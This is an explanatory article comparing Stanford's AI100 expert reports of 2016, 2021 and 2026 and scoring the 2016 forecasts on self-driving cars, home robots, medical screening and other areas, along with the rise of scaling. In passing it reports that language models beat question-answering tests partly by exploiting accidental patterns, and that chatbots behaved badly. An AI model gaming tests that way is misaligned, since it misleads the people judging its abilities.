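# How Stanford's AI100 Assessments Changed from 2016 and 2021 to 2026

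## What is the AI100 study, and how do its three reports differ?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a long-term assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society, based at Stanford University. Every five years, a panel of experts writes a report on the state of the technology, how it is changing people's lives and what may come next. The organisers intend to continue the study for at least a hundred years. Three reports have appeared, in September 2016, September 2021 and November 2026. The second and third panels answered the same twelve questions. All three panels wrote about the future as well as the present, so readers can now compare ten years of expert expectations with what happened.

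### Where the study came from

In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Barbara Grosz of Harvard, the first chair of AI100's governing committee, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who chaired the group that wrote AI100's first report, describe the panel in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). They say Horvitz intended the panel mainly for reflection within the field. AI researchers worked in subgroups with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law on near-term developments, long-term possibilities, and legal and ethical concerns. They then spent three days together at Asilomar in California comparing their findings.

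Their short report prompted wider debate than a document for colleagues usually does. According to AI100's website, the questions proved too large to settle in a single study. Horvitz proposed a century-long programme instead, and Stanford accepted in 2014. The founders expected to have several years to choose a topic and find authors. But Grosz and Stone recall that public interest in AI grew so fast in the few months after the December 2014 launch that the committee shortened the schedule. The first report came out 21 months after the launch.

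The Standing Committee, a rotating group from computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields, directs the study, sets the questions and recruits a Study Panel to write each report. The panel consists of researchers who build AI systems or study their social effects, and it disbands after finishing its report. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) handles the administration.

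In practice, the panel and the committee are less separate than this suggests. The 2021 panel thanked the committee for comments on everything from tone to single words, and thanked the committee's chair, Stone, for finding ways around the panel's disagreements. Stone had led the 2016 panel. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson also moved from the 2016 panel to the committee, and Sheila McIlraith, a committee member in 2021, now chairs it. So the three reports have different authors but some continuity in editorial supervision.

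AI100 is easy to confuse with the AI Index, another Stanford project that began as an offshoot of it. The Index has its own steering committee, published its first report in December 2017 and appears every year. Its staff collect and chart data. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), for example, reports that scores on one coding test rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year and that 88% of organisations had adopted AI. An AI100 panel may draw on such figures, but the panel's task is to judge what they mean.

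### Three panels, three charges

AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) examines daily life in a typical North American city up to 2030. The committee chose this narrow focus for the first panel after considering a survey of AI's subfields and a close study of one technology or one area of use. It chose cities because most people live in them, and limited the study to North America because it saw no way to do justice to cities worldwide in the time available. Stone's panel of 17 picked eight areas of city life, from transport to entertainment, and looked back fifteen years and forward fifteen for each. Because of its focus on cities, the report does not cover military uses of AI.

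Some readers complained that the first panel was too narrow in geography and discipline. Grosz and Stone agreed and blamed the rushed schedule. The committee added more members from the social sciences and humanities. In 2019, it also paid for two workshops, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One covered predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other covered AI in caring for people who need physical or emotional help.

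Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, then chaired a second panel, again of 17, which started in the autumn of 2020 and never met in person because of the pandemic. Its report, AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), covers the whole world and has no end date comparable to 2030. It consists of answers to twelve "standing questions", which the committee hoped later panels would answer too, and to two questions that came out of the workshops. Horvitz reasoned that it takes at least two points to define a line. The panel also annotated the 2016 report in an appendix, noting what had changed and what had not.

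The 2026 report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, came out on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in a news story in The Next Web titled *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, names three more members, Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan, who all work in Germany.

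This panel answered the twelve standing questions again, but replaced the workshop questions with two "deep dives", one on scaling and one on geopolitics. The study has also begun to assess its own predictions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the notice for a talk Wooldridge gave there a week after publication, he ended with the 2021 panel's predictions and why people inside the field had underestimated what was coming.

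### The twelve standing questions

The table puts the questions in plain words. The abbreviation SQ, for standing question, is AI100's own.

| No. | Question |
|---|---|
| SQ1 | Which pictures show important progress in AI and its influence? |
| SQ2 | What are the most important advances in AI? |
| SQ3 | Which big unsolved problems are the most inspiring? |
| SQ4 | How much better do we now understand the key mysteries of human intelligence? |
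| SQ5 | What are the prospects for more general AI, able to handle many kinds of task? |
| SQ6 | How have public feelings about AI changed, and how should experts inform and educate people? |
| SQ7 | What should governments do to make sure that people develop and use AI responsibly? |
| SQ8 | What should universities and companies each do in developing AI, putting it to use and studying its effects? |
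| SQ9 | What are the most promising opportunities for AI? |
| SQ10 | What are the most pressing dangers of AI? |
| SQ11 | How has AI affected social and economic relations? |
| SQ12 | Does it pay, in the long run, to build human ways of thinking into AI systems? |

Unlike the other questions, SQ1 has no claims to score. The 2021 panel answered it by putting one picture in each of the other sections, and later events can't confirm or refute a picture.

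The choice of pictures does date the 2021 report, though, because the panel still had to argue that an image generator was not simply retrieving pictures. One example in AI100's *What are some examples of pictures that reflect important progress in AI* is a set of images of a stained-glass window with a blue strawberry, which OpenAI's DALL-E made from a one-line description. When the panel tried a similar request in an ordinary image search, it got blue strawberries, blue windows, and windows with red strawberries. The panel inferred from this that DALL-E was combining features in new ways.

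### Some terms

DALL-E is an early example of *generative AI*, AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code. Older systems mostly sorted or scored things that already existed, such as payments that might be fraudulent or scans that might show a tumour. The term "generative AI" is in the title of the 2026 report because, according to Stanford HAI, this kind of AI went in five years from a research preview to something a large share of the world's population uses every day.

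Most written AI output comes from a *language model*, which is a type of neural network. A neural network is a very large set of simple calculations, and a computer adjusts its numerical settings over many examples until the results improve. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text and the task is to predict missing or following words. A model that does this well can write by predicting one word, adding it to the text and predicting again. It can answer questions and produce working computer code in the same way. The 2021 panel knew language models well and listed translation, speech recognition, writing aids and chatbots among their uses. It also highlighted the transformer, a neural network design that had become the standard choice for language.

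*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. Developers use some of it to train the model, while its settings are still changing. The finished model uses more each time it works on a problem, which is called *inference-time compute*. A model can increase this by, for instance, reasoning in steps before it answers. *Scaling* means improving AI by training larger models with more compute and more data. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), a summary of the 2026 report, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years and expects inference-time compute to matter more from now on.

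An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and software. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might read the program's files, change a line, run the tests, and try something else if one fails. The 2021 panel used the word in a broader, established research sense when it described an agent that earns a reward for exploring new parts of a problem. In that sense, an agent is any program that acts and receives feedback, whether or not it uses office software or the web.

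### What limits a comparison

The 2016 panel had no standing questions to answer. Its report touches on topics such as the dangers of AI and the future of work, but its focus was cities. A topic's absence from the 2016 report is therefore weak evidence of what the panel thought about it. Military AI, for example, was outside the panel's remit, so leaving it out does not show that the panel failed to foresee its rise. The 2021 panel treated military AI as a case study within a single answer, SQ7, and by Smith's account the 2026 panel calls it a transformative force in active conflicts.

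The panel's membership also changed. Only one member of the 2016 panel, the roboticist Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also sat on the 2021 panel. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, took part in both the 2021 and 2026 studies. When an answer differs between reports, the study's design gives no way to tell whether the world changed or different people read the same evidence differently. Ideally, the study would have kept a few members from one panel to the next and asked them to explain each change of mind.

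Some of the questions also invite new answers whatever happens. Each panel reviews progress since the previous report, so its list of the most important advances (SQ2) should be different every time, and a new list does not show that the old one was mistaken. SQ7, SQ8 and half of SQ6 are about what somebody *should* do. Events can make such advice look wise or foolish, but they cannot make it true or false as they can a prediction.

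The hardest limit, I think most forecasters would agree, is the prose.

The 2016 report's opening summary lists more self-driving cars among the things that "can be expected". Two pages later, the report says AI is "likely to transform transportation", and on the next page that autonomous transport "will soon be commonplace". Grosz and Stone changed "will" to "may" when they summarised the passage in 2018. None of these versions gives a probability, a date for "soon" or a number of cars that would count as commonplace, so a generous reader and a strict one can judge the same forecast quite differently.

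Readers also cannot tell how far the panellists agreed. Each of the three reports presents the views of a whole panel, and Grosz and Stone write that the first panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. That is a reasonable way to write a sober report for the public, but it removes the outlying opinions, which would be the most interesting to check ten years later.

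Finally, the reports take a long time to produce. The committee drew up the charge for the 2021 report in the summer of 2019, more than two years before publication. Constantin quotes the 2026 panel's warning that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

### How to judge answers and expectations

The Standing Committee wrote in the 2016 preface that it hoped the report would be useful for its failures in prediction as well as its successes. Using the report this way requires two fixed sets of categories, one for answers to the standing questions and one for statements about the future.

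An answer is *reversed* if the 2026 panel affirmed what the 2021 panel had denied, or the other way round. It has *changed in degree* if the panels agreed on the direction but differed over how much, how fast or how serious. It is *unchanged* if the substance is the same, even if the examples are new. It is *not comparable* if the panels were in effect discussing different things or if there is no claim to compare. SQ1 is in this last category.

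An expectation *held up* if what the panel described had happened by late 2026 or was clearly on course. It *partly held up* if it came true only in some places, in a weaker form or well behind schedule. It *failed* if events went the other way or nothing close to it occurred. It was *too vague to judge* if almost any outcome would fit it. For example, the 2016 panel wrote that if society approached AI with a more open mind, the technology could profoundly change society for the better in the coming decades. There is no way to tell whether society was open-minded enough, "could" rules out no outcome, and the coming decades have no set end date.

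Verdicts on the 2016 report are provisional because its expectations are for 2030, which is still more than three years away. An expectation that looks wrong in late 2026 may still come true by then.

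## What did the 2016 report expect of city life by 2030, and what has happened?

AI100's 2016 panel divided city life into eight areas and expected different obstacles in them. For transport and home robots, it thought the hard part would be building safe and reliable hardware. Healthcare and education would need machines that worked smoothly with doctors, nurses and teachers. The public would have to trust AI before it could do much for poor communities or for the police. In entertainment, the panel worried that people would spend less time with each other. In employment, it expected AI to replace tasks sooner than whole jobs.

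The 2021 panel annotated the 2016 report page by page, commenting on quoted phrases. Julie Shah, who sat on both panels, led this work. Many of the comments are only a line or two long, but they record what insiders thought of the forecasts about a third of the way to 2030. They also show how interest had shifted. The panel described progress in transport, home robots and healthcare. It discussed public safety, entertainment and poor communities mainly as areas of concern, and when it mentioned education, it mostly meant teaching people about AI.

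### Transport

The 2016 panel made its most confident forecasts about cars. It expected software to outperform people "in the near future" at the sensing that driving requires, with better planning to follow. As cars became better drivers than people, city-dwellers would own fewer of them and live farther from work, because they could work or relax on the way. Cities would need less parking, and in its overview the panel expected traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete. It also expected self-driving cars to raise life expectancy, because crashes are one of the biggest causes of accidental death in the United States.

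The transport chapter's only forecast date before 2030 comes from a Business Insider article headlined with a figure of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. The panel cited the article as a prediction of wide adoption by that year. It did not quite endorse the date, writing that large social changes would follow "if" people adopted the cars at the predicted speed. But it gave no reason to doubt the prediction and offered no slower one.

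The panel was optimistic after watching driverless cars advance much faster than expected, and it assumed this would continue. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles that no team finished. By 2016, Google's cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles, and Tesla had used a software update to add partial self-driving to cars its customers already owned. The panel noted that in 2000, few people had predicted that mainstream companies would be deploying autonomous cars by 2015.

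The 2021 panel wrote that the optimistic predictions of rapid progress in self-driving cars had "failed to materialize", and it called the 2020 date "overly optimistic, in retrospect". It explained that driving demands exceptional safety in complicated physical surroundings, which had proved harder and more expensive to achieve than people had expected. In one US city's trial of a self-driving shuttle, human attendants often had to take over, especially for left turns in traffic, and drizzle or a hardware fault could leave the shuttle unable to sense what was around it. The services that did work were helped by easy roads and good weather in Phoenix and, outside Beijing, by a fast mobile network that let remote drivers step in.

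The shuttle's problems also help show where the first panel went wrong. The panel saw hardware as the main barrier to self-driving cars, and thought that once the hardware was safe and robust enough, the cars might arrive so suddenly that they would surprise the public. It believed the software was nearly ready because computer vision was already close to human level on well-defined tasks. The panel was right to worry about hardware problems such as bad sensors. But to turn left across traffic, a car has to judge what several other drivers are about to do, and a high score at recognising objects in pictures is poor evidence that it can.

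In the chapter on home robots, the 2016 panel warned readers not to underestimate how hard it is to make reliable hardware for self-driving cars. The 2021 panel credited its predecessors with this warning. That seems fair, but a reader in 2016 who wanted to know when the cars were coming would have looked in the transport chapter, not the one on home robots.

The 2021 report no longer expected self-driving vehicles to arrive suddenly. It expected monitored taxis and delivery vehicles to appear gradually, in different cities and at different scales, more like the slow switch to flat-screen televisions than the fast switch to smartphones. It also quoted a prediction by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had sat on the 2016 panel, that driverless taxi services would reach 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028.

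This slower picture fits 2026 well. By early 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was providing 450,000 trips a week in five US cities, according to a summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* on the blog Virtual Uncle. In May, Waymo opened public rides in its first purpose-built taxi. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run commercial driverless services in cities including Beijing, Wuhan and Guangzhou. Apollo Go had reported a total of more than nine million rides by mid-2025.

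The technology works, and in some places a driverless taxi is an ordinary way to get across town. But the typical North American city, which the first panel set out to describe, still has no driverless taxis. Waymo's figure averages 90,000 trips a week in each of its five cities, which is a real business but far too small to empty the car parks. The larger changes the panel expected, in car ownership, commuting and the layout of cities, depend on most people using driverless cars most of the time, and the four years left until 2030 are a short time for that to happen.

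The 2016 report was more accurate about the form driverless cars would take. It said that ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft seemed "likely to be a major force towards self-driving cars", and the fully driverless cars of 2026 have reached the public mainly as taxis. A private owner would want a car that can go anywhere, but a taxi company can keep its cars within an area it knows well and send staff when one gets stuck.

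The 2016 panel was also right to be uneasy about cars that drive themselves only some of the time. It doubted that this stage could last, because people who come to trust the car pay less attention and become least reliable when they need to take over. According to the 2021 panel, three Tesla drivers had died since 2016 while using the company's Autopilot system, all in collisions that an alert driver could easily have seen coming. Simpler aids spread quickly in the same years. Blind-spot detection was available in 30% of new cars in 2016 and 90% in 2021.

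The 2016 panel did not expect flying quadcopters, or drones that can fly, swim and drive, to become a common means of transport by 2030. It thought widely used vehicles would still look and work much like those of 2016. Both expectations are holding up, although they were easier to get right than forecasts of change.

### Home and service robots

The 2016 panel had much lower hopes for robots indoors, largely because the previous fifteen years had been disappointing. The first commercial home robot, a vacuum cleaner called the Electrolux Trilobite, went on sale in 2001. The Roomba followed a year later at a tenth of the price. It had 512 bytes of working memory, and its most intelligent behavior was avoiding falls down the stairs. By 2016 its maker had sold about sixteen million Roombas, and robot vacuums had become much better at navigating. But few other home robots had found buyers. Real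 homes are full of steps, reliable moving parts are expensive, and there were few jobs that people would pay for a robot to do.

The panel expected special-purpose robots to deliver packages, clean offices and help with security over the next fifteen years. It thought costs and technical limits would restrict robots to narrow uses like these "for the foreseeable future", but it also saw reasons for faster progress. Phone makers' chips gave cheap devices a lot of computing power, video games had driven down the price of 3D sensors, and robots could pool what they learned in different homes. Hundreds of laboratories had also acquired cheap, safe robot arms. The panel thought the resulting research on handling objects would become useful in the home "perhaps around 2025", one of the few dates in the report.

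The 2016 report said that new uses for home robots had not materialised, and in 2021 the second panel wrote that nothing had changed. Robotics had made plenty of progress outside the home. Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas could run and do a backflip, and factory arms could pick randomly placed, overlapping objects out of a pile at a practical speed. Delivery robots carried books and food around a few campuses, but most types of robot had not left the laboratory.

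The second panel also thought that so many start-ups were building robots to keep people company because social interaction is easier to fake than physical skill. Understanding a person deeply is almost certainly harder than picking up a cup. But a simple conversation has some value even when the robot understands very little, while a half-successful grip breaks the cup. The panel worried about the ethics of such robots, since people are easily taken in by a machine that seems sociable.

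Handling objects is still the main problem for household robots in 2026. According to Virtual Uncle's summary of the AI Index, robots have a success rate of 12% on real household tasks, against 89.4% in simulation. These rates depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose, so the exact difference matters less than the fact that it is large. Real kitchens have complications that a simulation's programmers may not have anticipated, such as a sticking drawer, changing light or a wet towel on the counter.

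The forecast that robots would be usefully handling objects in the home by about 2025 therefore failed, but the forecast that they would stay confined to narrow jobs has proved correct. In 2018, Grosz and Stone warned against assuming that software able to drive a car should also be able to fold laundry, because the two activities make very different demands. Their warning was a good one, since Waymo's cars now complete hundreds of thousands of trips a week, while no robot can yet be trusted with the laundry.

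### Healthcare

The 2016 panel attached conditions to almost everything it said about medicine. AI could improve the lives of millions of people, but only if doctors, nurses and patients trusted it and if regulators and companies removed obstacles. The panel complained that the US Food and Drug Administration was slow to approve diagnostic software and that privacy law kept patient data away from programs that could use it. It was equally critical of electronic health record software, which interrupted doctors with pop-up warnings that they routinely dismissed.

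The 2016 report's clearest forecast was about medical images. The next fifteen years would "probably not bring fully automated radiology", but software would start to sort images by urgency or give them a second check, making the work faster and cheaper. The panel said progress had been slower than with ordinary photographs because radiologists have to decide whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer, which is much harder than telling a liver from a kidney.

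By 2021, companies were selling tools that identified eye and skin disorders and detected some cancers, and the second panel agreed that medical uses had accelerated. It also raised an obstacle the first panel had not mentioned. Neural networks start training from random settings, and two versions of a system that differ only in those starting settings can be equally accurate overall but give the same patient different diagnoses, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. The panel thought this arguably broke established principles of medical ethics.

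A large Swedish trial has since tested the forecast about images almost directly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, software first scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

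Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Interim figures had shown that AI cut the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%, according to the medical news service ecancer's report on the full results (January 2026).

The trial also counted interval cancers, the ones that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. This is a tougher test than counting the cancers that screening finds, because a programme can find more partly by picking up small tumours that would never have harmed anyone. A drop in interval cancers suggests that screening is catching dangerous ones earlier. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. AI probably saved a great deal of work without making screening worse, and may have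 made it better. That is very close to what the first panel predicted, and it happened four years before 2030.

Few medical uses of AI have evidence this good. Virtual Uncle, again citing the AI Index, describes a review of more than 500 studies of AI in clinical medicine. Nearly half of the studies relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used actual clinical data. A program that passes a written exam may still struggle with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

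Software that writes up doctors' notes is one of the most popular new uses of AI, but it was not on the first panel's list. According to the same summary, it has cut the time spent on documentation by up to 83% in some hospital systems, though "up to" and "some" suggest that this is the best case and not the usual one. The 2016 panel knew that doctors were overworked and hated their record-keeping software, and it hoped for assistants that could hold a free-form conversation. But the main uses it listed were decision support, patient monitoring, devices for surgery and care, and hospital management, and it saw paperwork more as a barrier to AI than as something AI could do.

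AI has made less progress in care for older people. The first panel noted that the number of elderly Americans would grow by more than half in fifteen years, and expected that a generation used to computers would welcome their help. It forecast an "explosion" of cheap sensors in the home, along with smart walkers, exoskeletons and, if robots became good enough with their hands, help with dressing and using the toilet. In 2021 the second panel called progress on physical assistance slow. By then it was also clear that sharing private information with relatives, or even doctors, was more complicated than the first panel had suggested. Robots still fail at most household tasks, so help with dressing and using the toilet is a long way off.

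### Education

In 2016, US high schools were already using a computer tutor, the Carnegie Cognitive Tutor, to teach mathematics. It gave hints when a student got stuck. The 2016 panel blamed schools' slow adoption of such tools on a lack of money and of solid evidence that they worked. It expected their use to expand significantly by 2030, "provided they can be meaningfully integrated with face-to-face learning". It did not expect them to fully replace teachers. The panel also expected online courses to become part of learning at every level, and virtual reality to let students explore anatomy, ancient ruins and other subjects.

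By 2016, online courses could enrol tens of thousands of students at once, but they often fell short of expectations because of the hype around them. San Jose State University paused its project with the online-course company Udacity in 2013 after disappointing student results, and the panel wrote that experiences like this had led to a more sober view. It also asked how spending less time face to face with their peers would affect students' social development.

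The 2021 panel's only comment in the appendix on the 2016 panel's plans for online learning was that students might watch ready-made videos and use AI to find the right one. This was soon outdated, because within two years people were asking chatbots to do their homework.

The 2016 panel expected teachers to still run classrooms, and they do. This was the most cautious part of its forecast and the only part that is easy to judge. The panel made a larger promise that AI would "enhance education at all levels", but did not say how to measure learning or how large the gain would be. Its forecast that tutoring software would spread "significantly" is not much easier to judge, because the panel gave no number and made the growth depend on how well schools combined the software with ordinary teaching.

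### Low-resource communities

The short chapter on poor communities consists mostly of examples. Illinois used predictive models to identify pregnant women at risk of complications, and Cincinnati used them to decide which buildings to inspect. Other models were designed to identify children at risk of lead poisoning before they were poisoned, since a blood test can detect lead only afterwards. In Los Angeles, researchers hoped to identify which of the city's more than 5,000 homeless young people could best spread advice about HIV among their friends. The 2016 panel wrote that AI "could help" such communities, given targeted funding and enough trust.

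The 2021 panel objected to the word "trust" because talk of building trust implies that the technology is fine and people only need to be persuaded to accept it. The panel wrote that bringing AI into a community in practice takes a lot of negotiation on all sides, and that the people it affects should have a say while designers are still working on it.

It also questioned the claim that AI might reduce discrimination because programs are "inherently more easily audited than humans". A program is easier to inspect than a person's mind, but a person can explain a decision when asked. For many AI systems' decisions, no meaningful explanation seemed to be available. This matters when a model is used to choose which homes to inspect, because a family whose home was not chosen may want to know why.

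The forecast is too vague to judge because the panel did not say how much funding or trust would count as enough. The panel also thought that work in North American cities might offer lessons for the poorest parts of the world, but did not say which lessons.

### Public safety

One of the 2016 report's firmest predictions was that the typical North American city "will rely heavily" on AI for public safety by 2030. The panel had in mind cameras that detect signs of a possible crime, surveillance drones, and predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. It also expected airport security to rely more on AI, and described plans for a tunnel that would check passengers as they walked through.

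The panel saw a risk that police would target innocent people. But it also thought "well-deployed" prediction tools could reduce human bias, and it wanted researchers to make sure they did. In 2018, Grosz and Stone included this passage among the report's most important messages and added a citation to reporting by the news organisation ProPublica as a real example of the danger.

By then it was becoming clearer that a model trained on arrest records learns where the police have made arrests, which is not the same as where people have committed crimes. If officers patrol one district more heavily, they make more arrests there, and the model's predictions direct them back to it. Better data would help, but the 2021 panel argued that bias comes from all the choices people make in building and using a system and that technical fixes can solve only part of the problem.

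The 2021 report described AI surveillance as widespread around the world and stressed its harms more than the 2016 report had. It also noted recent progress in limiting police use of facial recognition, which it attributed more to distrust of the police than of AI. Cameras meant to spot a crime in progress still worked poorly, because the events that matter are very rare and the software needed a great many realistic examples to learn from.

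Evidence up to 2021 suggests that the prediction was partly coming true. Police forces and governments were using more AI, as the panel expected, but some places had begun to restrict it and one of the main tools was not ready. The phrase "rely heavily" is open to interpretation, and over the next four years cities may reach that point or choose not to.

### Entertainment

The 2016 panel was least sure of its forecasts about entertainment, but they include some of its best. It wrote that tastes change, so it is hard to predict precisely what people will enjoy in fifteen years. It expected new tools to make it easier for amateurs to produce high-quality work, for instance by composing music. Automatic dubbing and translation would let producers adapt the same material cheaply for different audiences. People would also talk to their entertainment systems, and the conversation would become "progressively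 more human-like".

The 2016 panel mentioned WordsEye, a website that turned written descriptions into 3D scenes and was a distant precursor of later image generators. The 2021 panel, discussing the phrase about human-like conversation, said that language models produced the most human-like text. It added that developers were finding it hard to stop chatbots from behaving badly.

By 2026 generative AI is part of everyday life. An amateur can make a song or a short film with a few sentences of instruction, which goes well beyond the 2016 panel's example of choreographing a dance with an avatar. The panel also expected virtual reality to matter, but was less definite about it than about creative software, writing only that virtual reality "could enter our living rooms".

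The 2016 panel worried that screens were replacing time with friends and that media companies might become "Big Brothers" controlling what each person sees. It wondered whether society would prevent this. Beside that passage, the 2021 panel wrote, "Arguably, they emerged." By then, the debate about social networks had shifted from loneliness to misinformation and filter bubbles, in which people see mostly the news that others like them are reading.

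### Verdicts on the seven areas

The report predicted wide adoption of self-driving cars by 2020 and robots that could usefully handle objects in the home by about 2025, and neither happened on time. Most of the other verdicts below are provisional until 2030. The verdict on transport could change the most, because driverless taxis are spreading and whether the panel's forecast comes true depends on how many cities they reach.

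| Area | What the 2016 panel expected | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Self-driving cars become commonplace and reshape cities | Partly held up: driverless taxis work, but in few cities, and they have not reshaped the typical one |
| Home and service robots | Narrow uses only, with useful handling of objects at home around 2025 | Partly held up: uses are still narrow, but handling is well behind schedule |
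| Healthcare | AI assists doctors without replacing them, and helps older people at home | Partly held up: strong trial results in breast screening, slow progress in physical care |
| Education | AI tutors spread and improve learning, with teachers still in charge | Too vague to judge, except that teachers are still in charge |
| Low-resource communities | AI could help, given funding and trust | Too vague to judge |
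| Public safety | The typical city relies heavily on AI by 2030 | Partly held up, on evidence up to 2021 |
| Entertainment | More personal and interactive, with powerful tools for amateurs | Held up |

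## Did the reports foresee how far scaling would take AI?

The 2021 panel underestimated how far scaling would take AI. Its members knew that recent progress had come largely from training bigger neural networks on more data with more compute, and they named several of the language models that led to today's chatbots. But they thought this approach was running into problems and that researchers would have to go back to designing parts of their systems by hand. Over the next five years, developers mostly kept scaling up, and the results went well beyond anything in the 2021 report.

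The 2026 panel credits scaling with the main advances of the period but warns that it is reaching its limits. The 2021 panel gave a similar warning just before the boom.

### What the 2021 panel picked out

In response to SQ2, on the most important advances in AI, the 2021 panel said that most of the visible advances came from machine learning, especially deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The panel singled out generative adversarial networks (GANs) as a major breakthrough because they could produce fake images that pass for real ones.

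A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mix of real photographs and generated images, and estimates which are real. After each round, a program adjusts the discriminator to identify more fakes and the generator to produce fakes that the discriminator is more likely to accept. Both improve, and eventually the fakes look convincing. But GANs are hard to train. If one network gets too far ahead, the other stops learning, and a generator that finds a few images the discriminator always accepts may produce little else.

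When the panel published its report in September 2021, diffusion models were already overtaking GANs. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, by Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI, had appeared that May. To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to photographs, and the network learns to estimate the noise so that the program can subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, often guided by a written description. Training is steadier than with a GAN because there is no opposing network that can get ahead. In 2022, diffusion models such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion brought image generation to the public.

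One of the images the 2021 panel used to illustrate progress, a stained-glass window with a blue strawberry, came from the first DALL-E. DALL-E was related to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and predicted pieces of an image much as GPT-3 predicted words. The panel named GANs as the breakthrough, but this image was a product of large-scale prediction and did not come from a GAN either.

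The panel wrote that language models could produce news stories, poems and computer code that were often hard to tell from human work. The models had also beaten people on question-answering tests, but partly by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, and they did much worse on questions that people would naturally ask. The panel concluded that the models had no deep understanding of what they processed, which fundamentally limited their use in sensitive applications. It said users had to find tasks for which an incomplete mastery of language was good enough.

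This was a fair description of GPT-3, but the word "fundamentally" was wrong, because many of the weaknesses shrank when developers trained larger models for longer and with better methods. According to Stanford HAI, AI agents went from completing 12% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, to about 66%. Some weaknesses have shrunk less. The best model in the same report reads an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time, so the panel's advice about choosing suitable jobs is still useful.

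The answer to SQ2 has *changed in degree*. Both panels traced recent progress to large amounts of data and compute. Language models were one advance among several in 2021, alongside game-playing programs and better computer vision, but in 2026 they and other kinds of generative AI are the main advances.

### General methods and hand-built ones

SQ12 asks whether "building in how we think" works as an engineering strategy in the long run. The wording echoes *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Sutton argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds them back. He argued that general methods that improve with more compute work best in the end, and he named two of them, search (trying out many possibilities) and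 learning from data.

The 2021 panel was less sure. It compared the dispute between general and hand-coded methods to nature versus nurture, and wrote that the field had swung back and forth several times. In the 2010s, big data and faster processors had let deep learning beat hand-tuned programs. But the panel thought general methods were now meeting limits in available computation, model size, environmental sustainability and the supply of data. It also thought these methods failed on inputs slightly unlike their training examples and handled symbols without understanding their meaning. The panel saw these problems pushing researchers back towards specialised components. It wrote that deep learning's recent dominance "may be coming to an end", and that further progress would probably need both hand-coded and general methods, along with faster processors and bigger data.

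All of these limits were real, but the panel did not estimate how close they were. The supply of text would run out eventually, but in 2021 it was far from exhausted. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion, about fifty times as many.

The forecast about deep learning's dominance *failed*. The panel hedged with "may", but a reader would have taken the sentence as a warning that the approach was fading, and nearly every well-known AI system since then has used deep learning. The forecast that researchers would need both kinds of method *partly held up*. Today's agents depend on software that people designed for particular purposes, such as search engines, code interpreters and proof checkers, but a general model uses these as tools. The panel seems to have expected hand-built parts to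 make up for what general models could not learn, but the models learned much more of it than the panel thought they would.

### Why scaling worked

Language models learn from ordinary text without anyone having to label it. Older image-recognition systems needed people to mark thousands of photographs as "cat" or "dog". A language model learns by predicting the next word, which the text already contains. This gave developers trillions of examples at little cost.

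Predicting text also requires a wide range of skills. A model can guess the next word of a routine email from grammar and common phrases, but being able to do physics helps it predict the last line of a worked physics problem. Developers did not have to decide in advance which skills to teach, because training reinforced whatever improved the model's predictions.

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, made training on this scale practical. Earlier language networks processed a text one word at a time, and a computer had to finish each word before starting the next. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which calculates how relevant the earlier words are to each word and mixes in information from them in proportion to their relevance. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention can link "it" to "trophy". During training, the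 computer can do these calculations for all the words at once, which suits chips that carry out thousands of operations in parallel.

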